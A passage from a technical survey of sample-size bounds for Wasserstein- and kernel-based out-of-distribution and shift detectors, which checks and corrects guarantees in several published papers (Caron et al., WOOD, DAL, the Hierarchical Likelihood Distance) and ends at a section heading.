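*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) proves that, for shifts in the mean, the Gaussian-kernel test has the same asymptotic power as specialised high-dimensional t-tests, and that the bandwidth doesn't affect this power once it exceeds the median heuristic. The falling power therefore comes from not knowing the direction of the shift, which also weakens specialised tests of the mean. The paper also finds that faster versions of the test, which use fewer pairs of points, have lower power.

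### Projections

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a line, computes W1 there, and averages the result over all directions. It is an IPM whose test functions are averages of 1-Lipschitz functions of single projections. These averages are also 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, so the sliced distance never exceeds W1.

On a line, the expected distance between a distribution and its sample is at most the integral of √(F(1 − F)/n), where F is the cumulative distribution function. If the domain has Euclidean diameter D, its projection onto any line has length at most D, so the expected error is at most D/(2√n). On the ten-dimensional unit cube, D is √10, and 743 points are enough for an error of 0.2 with 95% confidence. The earlier lower bound for W1 with Euclidean distance requires at least 1.5 million points.

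Part of this saving comes from the change of units. If every point moves by the same vector v, then W1 is |v|, but the sliced distance is the average length of v's projection. That average is roughly |v|√(2/(πd)), or 0.26|v| in ten dimensions and 0.025|v| in 1,000. In ten dimensions, an error of 0.2 on the scale of |v| therefore corresponds to an error of 0.052 in the sliced distance, and achieving it takes about 11,100 points.

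The max-sliced distance takes the largest W1 over all directions instead of the average, so the distance between a distribution and a shifted copy is the full length of the shift. We have to bound the error in every direction simultaneously, which we can do by covering the directions to accuracy η with (3/η)^d vectors. Replacing a direction with the nearest of these vectors changes the error by at most 2ηD. A union bound over the vectors then gives an error of order √(d log n/n). For the ten-dimensional cube, this bound requires about 12,700 points for an error of 0.2.

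Projections differ greatly in how well they detect the parity fault. The distance is 0 on any fixed set of nine or fewer channels. The sliced distance is positive but at most 0.011, by a Fourier calculation, whereas a translation with the same W1 has a sliced distance of 0.13. The average sliced distance between two unshifted samples falls to about 0.011 only when each has roughly 7,000 points. The max-sliced distance is at least 0.158, because projecting with equal weights on all channels reveals the number of ones, which is always even under Q.

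### Gaussian smoothing

We can also keep all the Lipschitz test functions but smooth the distributions. Gaussian-smoothed W1 is the W1 distance after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both distributions. Smoothing never increases the distance, since we can add the same noise to both ends of each transport path.

The smoothed sample has a density, and at each point its error has a standard deviation of order 1/√n. To avoid edge effects, suppose the unit cube wraps around, so that points near opposite faces are close together and no two points are more than 1/2 apart in the maximum norm. Integrating the error of the density gives an expected smoothed W1 error of at most about

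(1/4) · (4πσ²)^(−d/4) / √n.

The exponent of n no longer contains d, but the constant grows exponentially with d when σ is small. In ten dimensions, halving σ multiplies the number of points the bound requires by 2¹⁰. For an average error of 0.2, that number is about 50 at σ = 0.2, 50,000 at σ = 0.1 and 51 million at σ = 0.05.

Smoothing with a larger σ hides more of the difference between P and Q. At σ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, the noise moves a point by 0.19 on average, so smoothing can lower the W1 distance by up to 0.38. In the parity example, smoothing reduces the total variation between P and Q from 1 to 0.022 at σ = 0.5 and to 0.00007 at σ = 1.

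### Entropic regularisation

Entropic regularisation changes the transport problem instead of the data. It minimises the average distance plus λ times the KL divergence between the transport plan and the plan that pairs points from P and Q independently. A larger λ favours more diffuse plans, which are much faster to compute.

The sampling error again has a dimension-free rate, which we can derive from the kernel argument. Suppose P is known. The dual of the regularised problem maximises E_P f + E_Q g, where g depends on f through

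g(y) = −λ log E_P exp((f(X) − |X − y|)/λ).

The function inside the logarithm is a positive mixture of kernel functions exp(−|x − y|/λ). The exponential of minus Euclidean distance is a positive definite kernel, so after rescaling, this mixture lies in the unit ball of the kernel's function class. On a domain of diameter D, its values are at least e^(−D/λ), where the logarithm has a slope of at most e^(D/λ). A batch of m points therefore raises or lowers the estimate by, on average, at most

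2λ · e^(D/λ) / √m

in each direction. For D = 1 and an average error of 0.2, this requires 1,365 points at λ = 0.5, 88,000 at λ = 0.2 and 490 million at λ = 0.1.

The dimension matters again when we want the regularised cost to approximate W1. If N cells of diameter s cover the domain, pairing points independently within cells shows that the cost exceeds W1 by at most 2s + λ log N. A ten-dimensional cube of Euclidean diameter 1 splits into 20¹⁰ cells of diameter 0.05, so log N is about 30. To keep this bound below 0.2, we need a λ of about 0.0033, and the factor e^(D/λ) is then about e³⁰⁰.

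The regularised cost is also positive when P = Q, so users often subtract half the cost from P to itself and half the cost from Q to itself. This corrected distance tends to W1 as λ shrinks to zero and to half the energy distance as λ grows. The energy distance, 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|, is a squared MMD with kernel −|x − y|, so entropic regularisation approaches a kernel method at large λ.

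### The Hierarchical Likelihood Distance

A detector can use a still smaller class, made up of combinations of a finite list of functions. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the list from a probabilistic circuit, a model of a joint distribution built from three types of node. Leaf nodes hold distributions of single variables, product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, and sum nodes average distributions over the same group of variables.

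For an input x, each node n gives a likelihood ℓₙ(x), the probability that the node assigns to its own variables. The method covers only discrete data, so these likelihoods lie between 0 and 1. The vector L(x) contains the likelihoods from m selected nodes, and the Hierarchical Likelihood Distance (HLD) is

HLD(P, Q) = |E_P L − E_Q L|.

The distance between the mean likelihood vectors E_P L and E_Q L is the MMD for the kernel L(x) · L(y), so it is an IPM by the same argument. Its test functions are a · L(x) with |a| ≤ 1, and the maximum is reached when a has the same direction as E_P L − E_Q L. Each of the m likelihoods in L has a variance of at most 1/4, so a batch of T points has an expected error of at most ½√(m/T). For the 81 leaf and sum nodes of the circuit for the Adult census data, this bound is about 0.2 with 506 points.

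The detector treats the circuit as a known P and needs no reference sample after training. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of L(X) under P. If the circuit splits its variables in a consistent hierarchy, multiplying and summing circuits gives the mean of L(X) and Σ exactly. When nothing has shifted, the squared distance has mean tr(Σ)/T and a variance of approximately 2tr(Σ²)/T². Bhumika K and colleagues approximate its distribution by a normal one and raise an alarm when the HLD exceeds

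√(tr(Σ)/T + (z/T)√(2tr(Σ²))),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% level.

The true distribution has a longer right tail than a normal one, so the false-alarm rate is slightly too high. If Σ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the rate for large batches is 6.8%. On tabular data drawn from the circuits themselves, the measured average rates ranged from 5.9% to 6.7%. The approximation is worse at stricter levels, with a rate of about 3% at a nominal 1% level in the supplement. Computing the exact quantile from the eigenvalues of Σ would avoid this error.

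### Results by batch size

The main experiments use five tabular datasets. The researchers train a circuit on one class of a dataset and treat another class as OOD, which gives 21 pairs. They run 500 trials for each pair and batch size, and compare against an MMD test whose reference sample is T points drawn from the circuit. The table shows average alarm rates at a 5% level.

| Batch size T | HLD, OOD data | MMD, OOD data | HLD, real ID data | MMD, real ID data |
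|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 68.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 93.2% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 17.8% | 80.7% |

A test that compares only the log-likelihood of the whole circuit detected 27.6% of OOD batches at T = 10 and 77.4% at T = 1,000. These rates are averages, and detection varied widely between datasets. At T = 10, the HLD detected 97.8% of shifts in Sensorless, a dataset of motor faults that accounts for ten of the 21 pairs, but only 11.7% in Connect-4, a dataset of board-game positions.

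The detector raises false alarms on real ID data because it tests whether the batch comes from the circuit's distribution, which differs from the training data's distribution because of the circuit's errors. As T grows, the threshold shrinks but this difference doesn't. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the false-alarm rate at T = 1,000 was 17.8%. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, where the circuit fits poorly, it was 82.3%. Calibrating on held-out ID batches would control these false alarms, but the method is meant to avoid needing such data. The MMD test has the same problem only because its reference points come from the circuit. With real ID points as the reference and a permutation threshold, its false-alarm rate would be at most 5%.

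The published results on which nodes to use are inconsistent. Bhumika K and colleagues state that the main experiments use leaf and sum nodes, but in their comparison of node types this combination has a detection rate of only 12.2% on Sensorless at T = 10. Leaf nodes alone reach 96.8%, close to the 97.8% in the main results.

### Shifts that the HLD misses

The HLD is zero whenever every selected node has the same average likelihood under P and Q. Each leaf node depends on a single variable, so a detector that uses only leaves misses any change in how variables depend on each other, such as the parity fault.

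Larger nodes do not always help. The simplest circuit for ten fair coin flips has leaves that assign probability 1/2 to each value and a product node that multiplies them. Every pattern has the same likelihood at every node, so the HLD is zero for every Q, even one where all ten flips are always 0.

Even when the HLD is positive, the scale of the likelihoods can make a shift hard to detect. Suppose one pattern has probability 0.01 under P, and the rest of the mass is spread over so many patterns that their likelihoods are practically zero. If Q never produces the common pattern, the average likelihood at the top node falls from 0.0001 to 0. Under P, the batch average has a standard deviation of about 0.001/√T, because only one point in 100 contributes to it. The detector therefore misses every shifted batch of fewer than 330 points and detects every larger one.

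This may explain a result on Sensorless, where sum nodes alone detected essentially none of the shifted batches at T = 50 or T = 100, fewer than a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would have detected.

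## Published guarantees for Wasserstein-based detectors, checked

Three papers on OOD detection prove guarantees that involve a Wasserstein distance. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (*A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, 2024) study a test that compares a batch with a fitted model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (*WOOD*, 2021) and Wang, Fang and colleagues (*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2023) train image classifiers to recognise single OOD inputs. The 2023 method is called DAL. The papers apply the distance to different things, so their sample sizes aren't comparable.

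| Method | Distance between | Samples in the theorem | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Caron and colleagues | a fitted model and a batch | batch points | power |
| WOOD | one softmax output and a class label | training images, ID and OOD | loss above the best possible |
| DAL | training outliers and unseen outliers | training images, ID and OOD | loss on ID data and unseen outliers |

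### A power theorem with a √m scaling

Caron and colleagues fit a model P to the training data and then treat it as a known reference. For a batch of m points, their statistic is √m times the plug-in estimate of W_p(P, Q), where p = 1 gives W1. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a critical value λ, which training data supply. Four theorems describe the power against shifted distributions Q that may move closer to P as m grows:

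- If √m · W_p(P, Q) tends to infinity, the power tends to 1.
- If √m · W_p(P, Q) ≥ Δ ≥ λ, the power is at least 1 − exp(−c(Δ − λ)²).
- If √m · W_p(P, Q) tends to 0, the power is at most α in the limit.
- If √m · W_p(P, Q) tends to some δ below λ, the power is at most exp(−c(λ − δ)²).

The constant c depends on p and the tails of the distribution. Together, the theorems imply that the smallest detectable shift is of order 1/√m in every dimension, where 1/√m is 0.001 for a million points.

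The proofs start by using the triangle inequality to show that the statistic is at least √m · W_p(P, Q) − √m · W_p(Q, Qₘ), where Qₘ is the batch. The consistency proof assumes that √m · W_p(Q, Qₘ) stays bounded and that λ converges as m grows. For W1, both assumptions hold for bounded data on a line but fail for continuous data in d ≥ 3 dimensions, because the distance between a distribution and its sample is at least of order m^(−1/d). If Q is uniform on the ten-dimensional cube, √m · W1(Q, Qₘ) is at least 5.5 for 500 points and 217 for five million. For p = 2, √m · W2(Q, Qₘ) is unbounded even when Q is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, because W2(Q, Qₘ) is of order m^(−1/4).

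The consistency theorem itself is false in more than four dimensions. In the earlier example, Q occupies a random half of 10¹⁰ cell centres and W1(P, Q) is at least 0.05, so √m · W1 is at least 5 for a batch of m = 10,000. But 99% of batches of this size from Q contain no repeats, and batches without repeats have the same distribution under P and Q when averaged over the possible choices of Q. No test at level 0.05 can therefore have an average power above about 6% over those choices.

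The same construction works with a fixed P. Let P be uniform on the cube, divide the cube into slightly more than m² cells, and let Q be uniform on a random half of them. Then √m · W1(P, Q) grows roughly like m^(1/2−2/d), which is m^0.3 in ten dimensions. Yet for every test, there is some choice of Q for which the test's power tends to its level.

### The missing sample-size condition

The explicit lower bound on power uses a 2007 inequality by Bolley, Guillin and Villani. The inequality assumes that Q satisfies a transport inequality, W_p(Q, R) ≤ √((2/φ) · KL(R‖Q)) for every distribution R, which limits how heavy the tails of Q can be. For any d′ > d and φ′ < φ, and a large enough sample size N, the probability that W_p(Q, Q_N) exceeds ε is at most exp(−γφ′Nε²/2). The factor γ is 1 for p < 2 and about 0.17 for p = 2.

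Caron and colleagues print the condition on N as N ≥ N₀ · max(ε^(−d′+2), 1). Read literally, this contradicts the n^(−1/d) lower bound. In three dimensions with d′ = 3.5, a sample of N = ε^(−2.5) points satisfies the printed condition for small ε, so the inequality would imply that W1 is below ε with probability close to 1. But for the uniform distribution, W1 is at least of order N^(−1/3) = ε^0.83, which is larger than ε.

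The minus sign applies to all of d′ + 2, so the condition is N ≥ N₀ · max(ε^(−(d′+2)), 1). This has the same form as the sample size from the single-list argument, which grew like t^(−(d+2)).

The power proof applies the inequality with ε = (Δ − λ)/√m and omits the condition. Restoring it gives

(Δ − λ)/√m ≥ (N₀/m)^(1/(d′+2)).

The proof therefore guarantees power only for shifts larger than order m^(−1/(d′+2)). For a million points in ten dimensions, with d′ close to 10, this threshold is 0.32 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

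### A proof without the condition

For W1 on a domain of diameter D, the earlier argument from averages proves the lower bound on power for every m. If √m · W1(P, Q) ≥ Δ ≥ λ, the detector misses the shift only when the estimate falls at least (Δ − λ)/√m below its average. By McDiarmid's inequality, the power is therefore at least

1 − exp(−2(Δ − λ)²/D²).

This is the published formula with an explicit constant. The dimension now enters only through λ, which grows at least like m^(1/2−1/d) when P is uniform on the cube. In ten dimensions with 500 points, λ is at least 5.46, so the threshold for the distance itself is at least 0.244. The bound guarantees 95% power only for shifts at least 0.055 above the threshold, which here means shifts of at least 0.30.

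The growth of λ also invalidates the upper bound exp(−c(λ − δ)²). In the same example, with c close to 2 and δ close to 0, the formula gives an alarm probability below 10⁻²⁵. But the detector is built to alarm on 5% of unshifted batches, and a tiny change in P hardly alters that rate.

### Small shifts that are easy to detect

Caron and colleagues also write that no test can have high power when √m · W_p(P, Q) tends to 0. For a counterexample, let P put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let Q put half at 1/m and half at 1 + 1/m. Every point moves by 1/m, so √m · W_p(P, Q) = 1/√m, which tends to 0. A detector that raises an alarm for any reading other than 0 or 1 detects this shift from a single point and never gives a false alarm.

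The W1 test misses this shift. Its estimate is mostly chance imbalance between the two groups of readings, which is of order 1/√m, and the shift changes the estimate by at most 1/m. The power therefore tends to α, as the theorem states.

A more extreme example contradicts the theorem even for the W1 test. Suppose P always produces 0 and Q always produces 1/m. Every unshifted estimate is 0, so λ = 0, and every shifted batch triggers an alarm. The error in the proof is the inference from √m · W_p(P, Q) → 0 to Q = P.

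A correct condition uses total variation (TV), measured here on a scale from 0 to 2. We can pair a batch of m samples from P with a batch of m samples from Q so that the two are identical with probability at least 1 − m · TV/2. If m · TV tends to 0, no test has power above α in the limit. In both examples TV is 2, the maximum, although the Wasserstein distance is tiny. The 1/√m limit does apply to some shifts, such as moving a small mass from one end of an interval to the other.

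### What the experiments measure

The first experiment of Caron and colleagues uses 500 simulated training points with 100 coordinates, which depend on two hidden factors. They fit a factor model and describe the hidden factors of each batch by a two-dimensional Gaussian. They then compute W2, the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetrised KL) between Gaussians. For W2 the formula is

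W2² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₂^(1/2))^(1/2)).

This statistic needs only means and covariances, whose errors shrink like 1/√m in any fixed dimension. The experiment therefore avoids the slow convergence that invalidates the theorems for general continuous data, but the statistic misses any shift that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. Caron and colleagues vary the shift in the mean from zero to one standard deviation and report AUROC, which rises to about 95% for all three measures. They don't vary the batch size, so the experiment doesn't show how power depends on m.

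AUROC also doesn't use the critical value. The experiment's split into 80% training and 20% validation data suggests five folds. If so, its calibration is too coarse for a 5% level, because a new unshifted value exceeds the largest of five exchangeable values with probability 1/6, or about 17%.

In the second experiment, a classifier trained on MNIST digits receives images, half of them from Fashion-MNIST. For each image, the detector computes a distance between the classifier's ten class probabilities and the uniform distribution. With the Wasserstein distance, the AUROC is 85.3%, compared with 84.8% for entropy, 84.5% for KL divergence and 79.9% for the largest softmax probability. The detector uses a sample of one image each time and does not compare distributions of images.

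The lead over entropy is probably too small to matter. The KL divergence from the class probabilities to the uniform distribution equals log 10 minus their entropy, so the two scores rank images identically. But their AUROCs differ by 0.3 points, so Caron and colleagues either reversed the divergence or used different runs or estimates.

### WOOD: softmax outputs and labels

WOOD also works with class probabilities. Its score for an image x is the smallest Wasserstein distance between the softmax output f(x) and a one-hot label, which gives one class probability 1 and all others 0. Moving probability between any two different classes costs 1 in the simpler version, so turning f(x) into the label for class k costs 1 − f_k(x). The score is therefore

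s(x) = 1 − max over k of f_k(x).

This ranks images exactly as the largest softmax probability does, a standard baseline. A second version uses costs that depend on f(x), and its score reduces to 1 − Σ f_k(x)². Any improvement over the baseline therefore comes mainly from training. Wang and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy on labelled ID images minus β times the average score on OOD training images, with β = 0.1.

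Their theorem compares the expected loss of the trained classifier with the lowest expected loss in its class. It assumes independent training samples. Let p_min be the smallest softmax probability that the classifier gives to any class on ID data. For N labelled ID images, the ID part of the bound is

(4√2/p_min) · R_N(F) + 2 · ((1 − p_min)/p_min) · √(log(1/δ)/(2N)),

where R_N(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the classifiers. A similar pair of terms covers the OOD training images, without p_min.

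The factor 1/p_min comes from the slope of the cross-entropy. When the correct class has probability p, the loss is −log p, which has slope 1/p in absolute value, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/p_min. The proof obtains √2/p_min because it treats the label as a second input.

The factor (1 − p_min)/p_min comes from the proof's bound on the range of the loss, which McDiarmid's inequality requires. This bound is looser than necessary because −log p never exceeds log(1/p_min), which is far smaller when p_min is small. The next table shows the effect for 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05.

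| p_min | Largest possible cross-entropy | Published confidence term | Same term with the correct range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.090 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.046 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 0.092 |

With ten classes, p_min can be 0.1 only if the classifier assigns all classes equal probability on every ID image. A classifier that assigns 99.9% probability to one class gives at least one other class a probability of about 0.0001 or less, so accurate training leads to the last row. In that row, the published term is more than ten times the largest possible cross-entropy, so the bound is vacuous.

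Correcting the range repairs the confidence term but leaves the complexity term. Suppose the class had only two members, which always gave the correct class probability 0.0001 or 0.9. On 60,000 images its Rademacher complexity is about 0.0015, and multiplying by 4√2/p_min gives 83. We can avoid the factor 1/p_min by measuring the complexity of the logits, the values that the softmax turns into probabilities. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 per unit of Euclidean distance between logit vectors, whatever p_min is. (The proof also applies a contraction lemma for real-valued functions to classifiers with several outputs, so it needs the vector-valued version.)

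Even a repaired bound would apply to the training loss, not to the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. It would also cover only outliers from the same distribution as the OOD training images.

The experiments have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues test five pairs of datasets and mention no separate set of training outliers, so the OOD training images appear to come from the same dataset as the OOD test images. With CIFAR-10 photographs as ID data and SVHN house numbers as OOD data, WOOD with the simpler cost accepts 0.05% of OOD images when it accepts 95% of ID images. ODIN, which rescales the softmax, accepts 15.9%, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distances between features accepts 18.7%. For three pairs, the paper reports a rate below 0.000001, but each of those test sets contains only 10,000 OOD images. Zero errors in 10,000 independent images would show only that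 the true rate is below about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues do not vary the number of training images or compute the bound in any experiment.

### DAL: a ball around the training outliers

DAL addresses the difference between training outliers and deployment outliers. It builds on outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to label ID images correctly and to give nearly uniform class probabilities on auxiliary outliers. Let A be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers and O the distribution of the deployment outliers. If the outlier loss is L-Lipschitz in the input, its average under O exceeds its average under A by at most L · W1(O, A).

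DAL minimises the worst average outlier loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the auxiliary sample. This looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but a duality theorem turns it into a separate search for each outlier. For a loss ℓ and a distance ρ(x′, x) between inputs, the worst average equals the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of

γρ + (1/m) Σᵢ sup over x′ of [ℓ(x′) − γ · ρ(x′, xᵢ)],

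where m is the number of auxiliary outliers and ρ alone denotes the radius. Each outlier xᵢ moves to a place where the loss is higher, at a price of γ per unit of distance.

The covering-number theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes independent samples and losses between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t), the trained classifier's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a sum of four terms. Two are confidence terms of order M√(t/n) and M√(t/m), where n is the number of ID images. The other two are entropy integrals, one for each sample. The integral for the auxiliary outliers is

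αb₁ · M^(3/2)/(ρ√m) · ∫ √(log N(Mu, F)) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Here F contains the outlier losses of all networks in the class, α is the weight of the outlier loss, and b₁ is an unspecified universal constant. Because of such constants, the theorem doesn't give a number of samples.

This term can't be correct for a universal b₁. If we measure distances in millimetres instead of metres, ρ becomes 1,000 times larger, but the ball contains the same distributions and the risks don't change. Yet the term shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and smaller units would make it as small as we like. A class large enough to memorise the auxiliary sample would then have almost no estimation error, which is false.

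The correct term follows from the cover. If two losses differ by at most ε everywhere, their worst-case versions for the same γ also differ by at most ε, because taking a supremum can't increase the difference. The same cover therefore works for the worst-case losses, and M replaces M^(3/2)/ρ. We also have to cover γ, which lies between 0 and M/ρ. On a domain of diameter D, this adds only a logarithm of D/ρ to the entropy.

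A corollary covers the network's k parameters instead of its functions, as we did for neural-network test functions. The ID entropy term becomes

b₀ · √(M · Λ · diam(W) · k/n),

where Λ is the Lipschitz constant in the parameters and diam(W) is the diameter of the parameter set. The rate 1/√n doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but k is large. The network in the main experiments, WideResNet-40-2, has about 2.2 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so √(k/n) is 6.6. If some parameters give a loss near 0 on an image and others a loss near M, then Λ · diam(W) is at least about M. The term is then at least 6.6b₀M, which is vacuous unless b₀ is below about 0.15. The chaining arguments derived earlier had constants of 5.7 and 12.

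### A gap that more data cannot close

For the unseen outliers, the theorem adds a term

αL · max(W1(O, A) − ρ, 0).

It doesn't contain n or m, so collecting more ID images or more auxiliary outliers leaves it unchanged. To change it, the user has to choose outliers closer to the unseen ones or increase ρ. The user can't check either choice at training time, because nobody has a sample from O then.

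Increasing ρ raises a lower bound on the worst-case outlier loss, which we can derive with the same kind of mixture that Wang and colleagues use in their proof. Let I be the distribution of ID images, and replace a fraction u of A with I. The mixture is at distance u · W1(I, A) from A, so it lies in the ball when u = ρ/W1(I, A). The worst-case outlier loss is therefore at least u times the average outlier loss on ID images. If there are ten classes and the classifier is certain of its answer on every ID image, that average is at least log 10 ≈ 2.3. With ρ equal to half of W1(I, A), the worst-case loss is then at least 1.15, however much data the classifier was trained on.

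If ρ reaches W1(I, A), the ball contains the ID distribution itself, and the training objective rewards both certain and uniform predictions on the same images. The gap closes only when ρ is at least W1(O, A). The guarantee is therefore most useful when the unseen outliers are much closer to the auxiliary outliers than the ID images are.

The theorem describes a ball in a fixed input space, but the algorithm perturbs the features in the network's last layers, using ten gradient steps to approximate the worst case. These features change during training, so a ball of fixed radius in feature space doesn't correspond to a fixed set of image distributions.

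Wang and colleagues draw auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, remove images with in-distribution labels, and test on five other datasets. The table shows the mean FPR95 (lower is better). The POEM method selects informative auxiliary outliers.

| ID data | No auxiliary outliers, largest softmax probability | Outlier exposure | POEM | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
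| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 29.7% |

The gains over outlier exposure vary with the unseen data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 falls from 46.7% to 19.4% on SVHN, but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on Places365, a collection of scenes. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as the unseen outliers, it falls from 29.4% to 25.5%.

One experiment partly tests the theorem by varying the ball's radius, ρ. With large perturbation steps, training can fail at ρ = 100, while a smaller radius such as 0.5 avoids the failure. This fits the theorem's prediction that a large ball makes results worse. The experiments don't measure W1(O, A) or L, so they can't show whether the gap term predicts the error on a particular dataset.

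A 2025 successor, W-DOE, also widens the range of training outliers and measures that range with a Wasserstein distance. It creates new outliers implicitly, by perturbing the network's parameters.

### What ID data alone can teach

DAL uses auxiliary outliers partly because theoretical results on learning without them are discouraging. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs for all pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study which assumptions make OOD detection learnable. Their learner is trained only on ID samples and then classifies single inputs from a mixture of ID and OOD data.

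The paper distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance, achieves a given error and confidence for every pair of distributions in a class. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops eventually with a good detector, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the distribution. A user who wants to know beforehand how much data to collect needs uniform learnability.

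Assuming that ID and OOD inputs never coincide isn't enough for either kind. Suppose ID data are uniform on all but one of a million points, and every OOD input is the missing point. After 1,000 samples, a detector that accepts all unseen points accepts every OOD input, and one that rejects all unseen points rejects at least 99.9% of ID inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no method achieves an expected risk below a(1 − a) for all pairs of ID and OOD distributions with disjoint supports, where a is the fraction of OOD inputs. Their proof uses a class whose VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings the class can produce, is 1. This disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension suffices whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

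Detection becomes possible if the two supports are more than a known distance τ apart. The learner accepts every input within τ of an ID sample and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an OOD input. It errs only by rejecting ID inputs that are more than τ from every sample. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works non-uniformly in general, and uniformly when the ID support has a known maximum diameter.

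We can calculate a sample size for this detector with covering numbers. Divide the unit cube into N = (1/τ)^d cells of side τ, in the maximum norm. Once a cell contains a sample, the detector accepts the whole cell. A cell of probability p remains empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and p(1 − p)ⁿ is at most 1/(en), so the expected share of ID inputs that the detector rejects is at most

N/(en).

For τ = 0.1 and a rejection rate of 5%, this guarantee requires about 7,400 samples in three dimensions and 7.4 × 10¹⁰ in ten. Even a better proof could not avoid the need for billions of samples in ten dimensions. If P puts equal mass on a grid of 10¹⁰ points with spacing 1/9, each sample lets the detector accept only one grid point, so accepting 95% of ID inputs takes at least 9.5 billion samples.

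A user who doesn't know the diameter can't fix the number of samples in advance, but can check whether the detector has seen enough. If it accepts 59 fresh ID inputs in a row, its rejection rate on ID inputs is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it fails, the user collects more samples and tries again, with a stricter check each time to limit the total probability of error.

An assumption that a density is smooth can replace the assumption of a gap between the supports. Suppose the OOD density is Hölder continuous, so it changes by at most C · r^γ over a distance r. Because this density is zero on the ID support, it is at most C · r^γ within r of any ID sample. For ID data in the unit cube, a detector that accepts everything within r of a sample therefore accepts at most a fraction C · r^γ · (1 + 2r)^d of OOD inputs. With C = γ = 1 in three dimensions, this bound is below 5% at r = 0.039, and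 about 130,000 ID samples keep the expected fraction of ID inputs rejected below 5%. If the ID density is smooth instead, the learner estimates it and accepts regions where it is high.

If the ID support is convex and disjoint from the OOD support, a learner can accept the convex hull of its samples without accepting any OOD inputs, but it may still reject most ID inputs. Suppose 99% of the ID mass lies on a circle and 1% lies inside it. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector rejects at least 99% of ID inputs. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules out this case and makes detection non-uniformly learnable. Detection is still not uniformly learnable in two or more dimensions, because a density can concentrate in an arbitrarily thin ring.

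These results concern single inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest unlabelled test batches as a direction for further work.

The batch problem can still be hard when P and Q have disjoint supports. Let P be uniform on a random half of the 10¹⁰ cell centres and Q on the other half, so that W1(P, Q) is at least 0.1. Samples of 10,000 points from P and Q share no point, but neither do two samples of that size from the same half 98% of the time. A test at level 0.05 that isn't given the halves has an average power of at most about 7%.

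## When a bound tells a user something

A guaranteed error of 0.07 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the domain and the shifts the user wants to catch. Let η again be the bound on the total sampling error of the two samples, here with 95% confidence. If η is at least the domain's diameter D, the bound is vacuous.

The next comparison is with the smallest shift that matters. Suppose the loss of the deployed model changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The average loss then rises by at most L · W1(P, Q), so a user who tolerates a rise of a can ignore any shift smaller than a/L. For L = 2 and a = 0.1, that is 0.05. The bound guarantees detection of such a shift only if η, plus the allowance r for random variation in the estimate, is below 0.05. (The share of wrong answers has no such L, because it jumps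 at the boundary between two classes.)

The user should also compare η with the W1 distances from the reference sample to several held-out ID batches, where nothing has shifted. Suppose 512-dimensional features form ten tight clusters like those in the earlier example. A bound for the whole 512-dimensional cube is vacuous, but batches of 500 differ from a reference sample of 50,000 by at most about 0.08 on average. A measured value this far below η means that the data are much easier than the worst case. If the measured distances are larger than the smallest shift that matters, the user needs larger batches, different features or a different distance, because a tighter bound won't help.

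### An audit of 50,000 reference points

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the ResNet-18 image classifier passes 512 features to its last layer. The table applies the earlier bounds to 50,000 independent points in the unit cube, with distances measured in the maximum norm. The third column gives the nearest-point lower bound for a uniform distribution, and the last gives the bound from matching mass in cells, which holds with 95% confidence.

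| Dimension d | n^(−1/d) | Error is at least | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1 (vacuous) |

In three dimensions the reference sample is large enough for many purposes, but the detector also needs a batch, and a batch of 500 raises η to 0.39. Reducing η to 0.2 takes about 8,300 batch points. In ten dimensions with a batch of 500, η is 1.45, so the bound is vacuous even though the reference error alone is below the diameter.

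In 512 dimensions, a better proof could not make the estimate accurate, because the sample is far from the distribution it was drawn from. A new point from that uniform distribution is typically about 0.86 from the nearest of the 50,000 reference points.

### The dimension of real features

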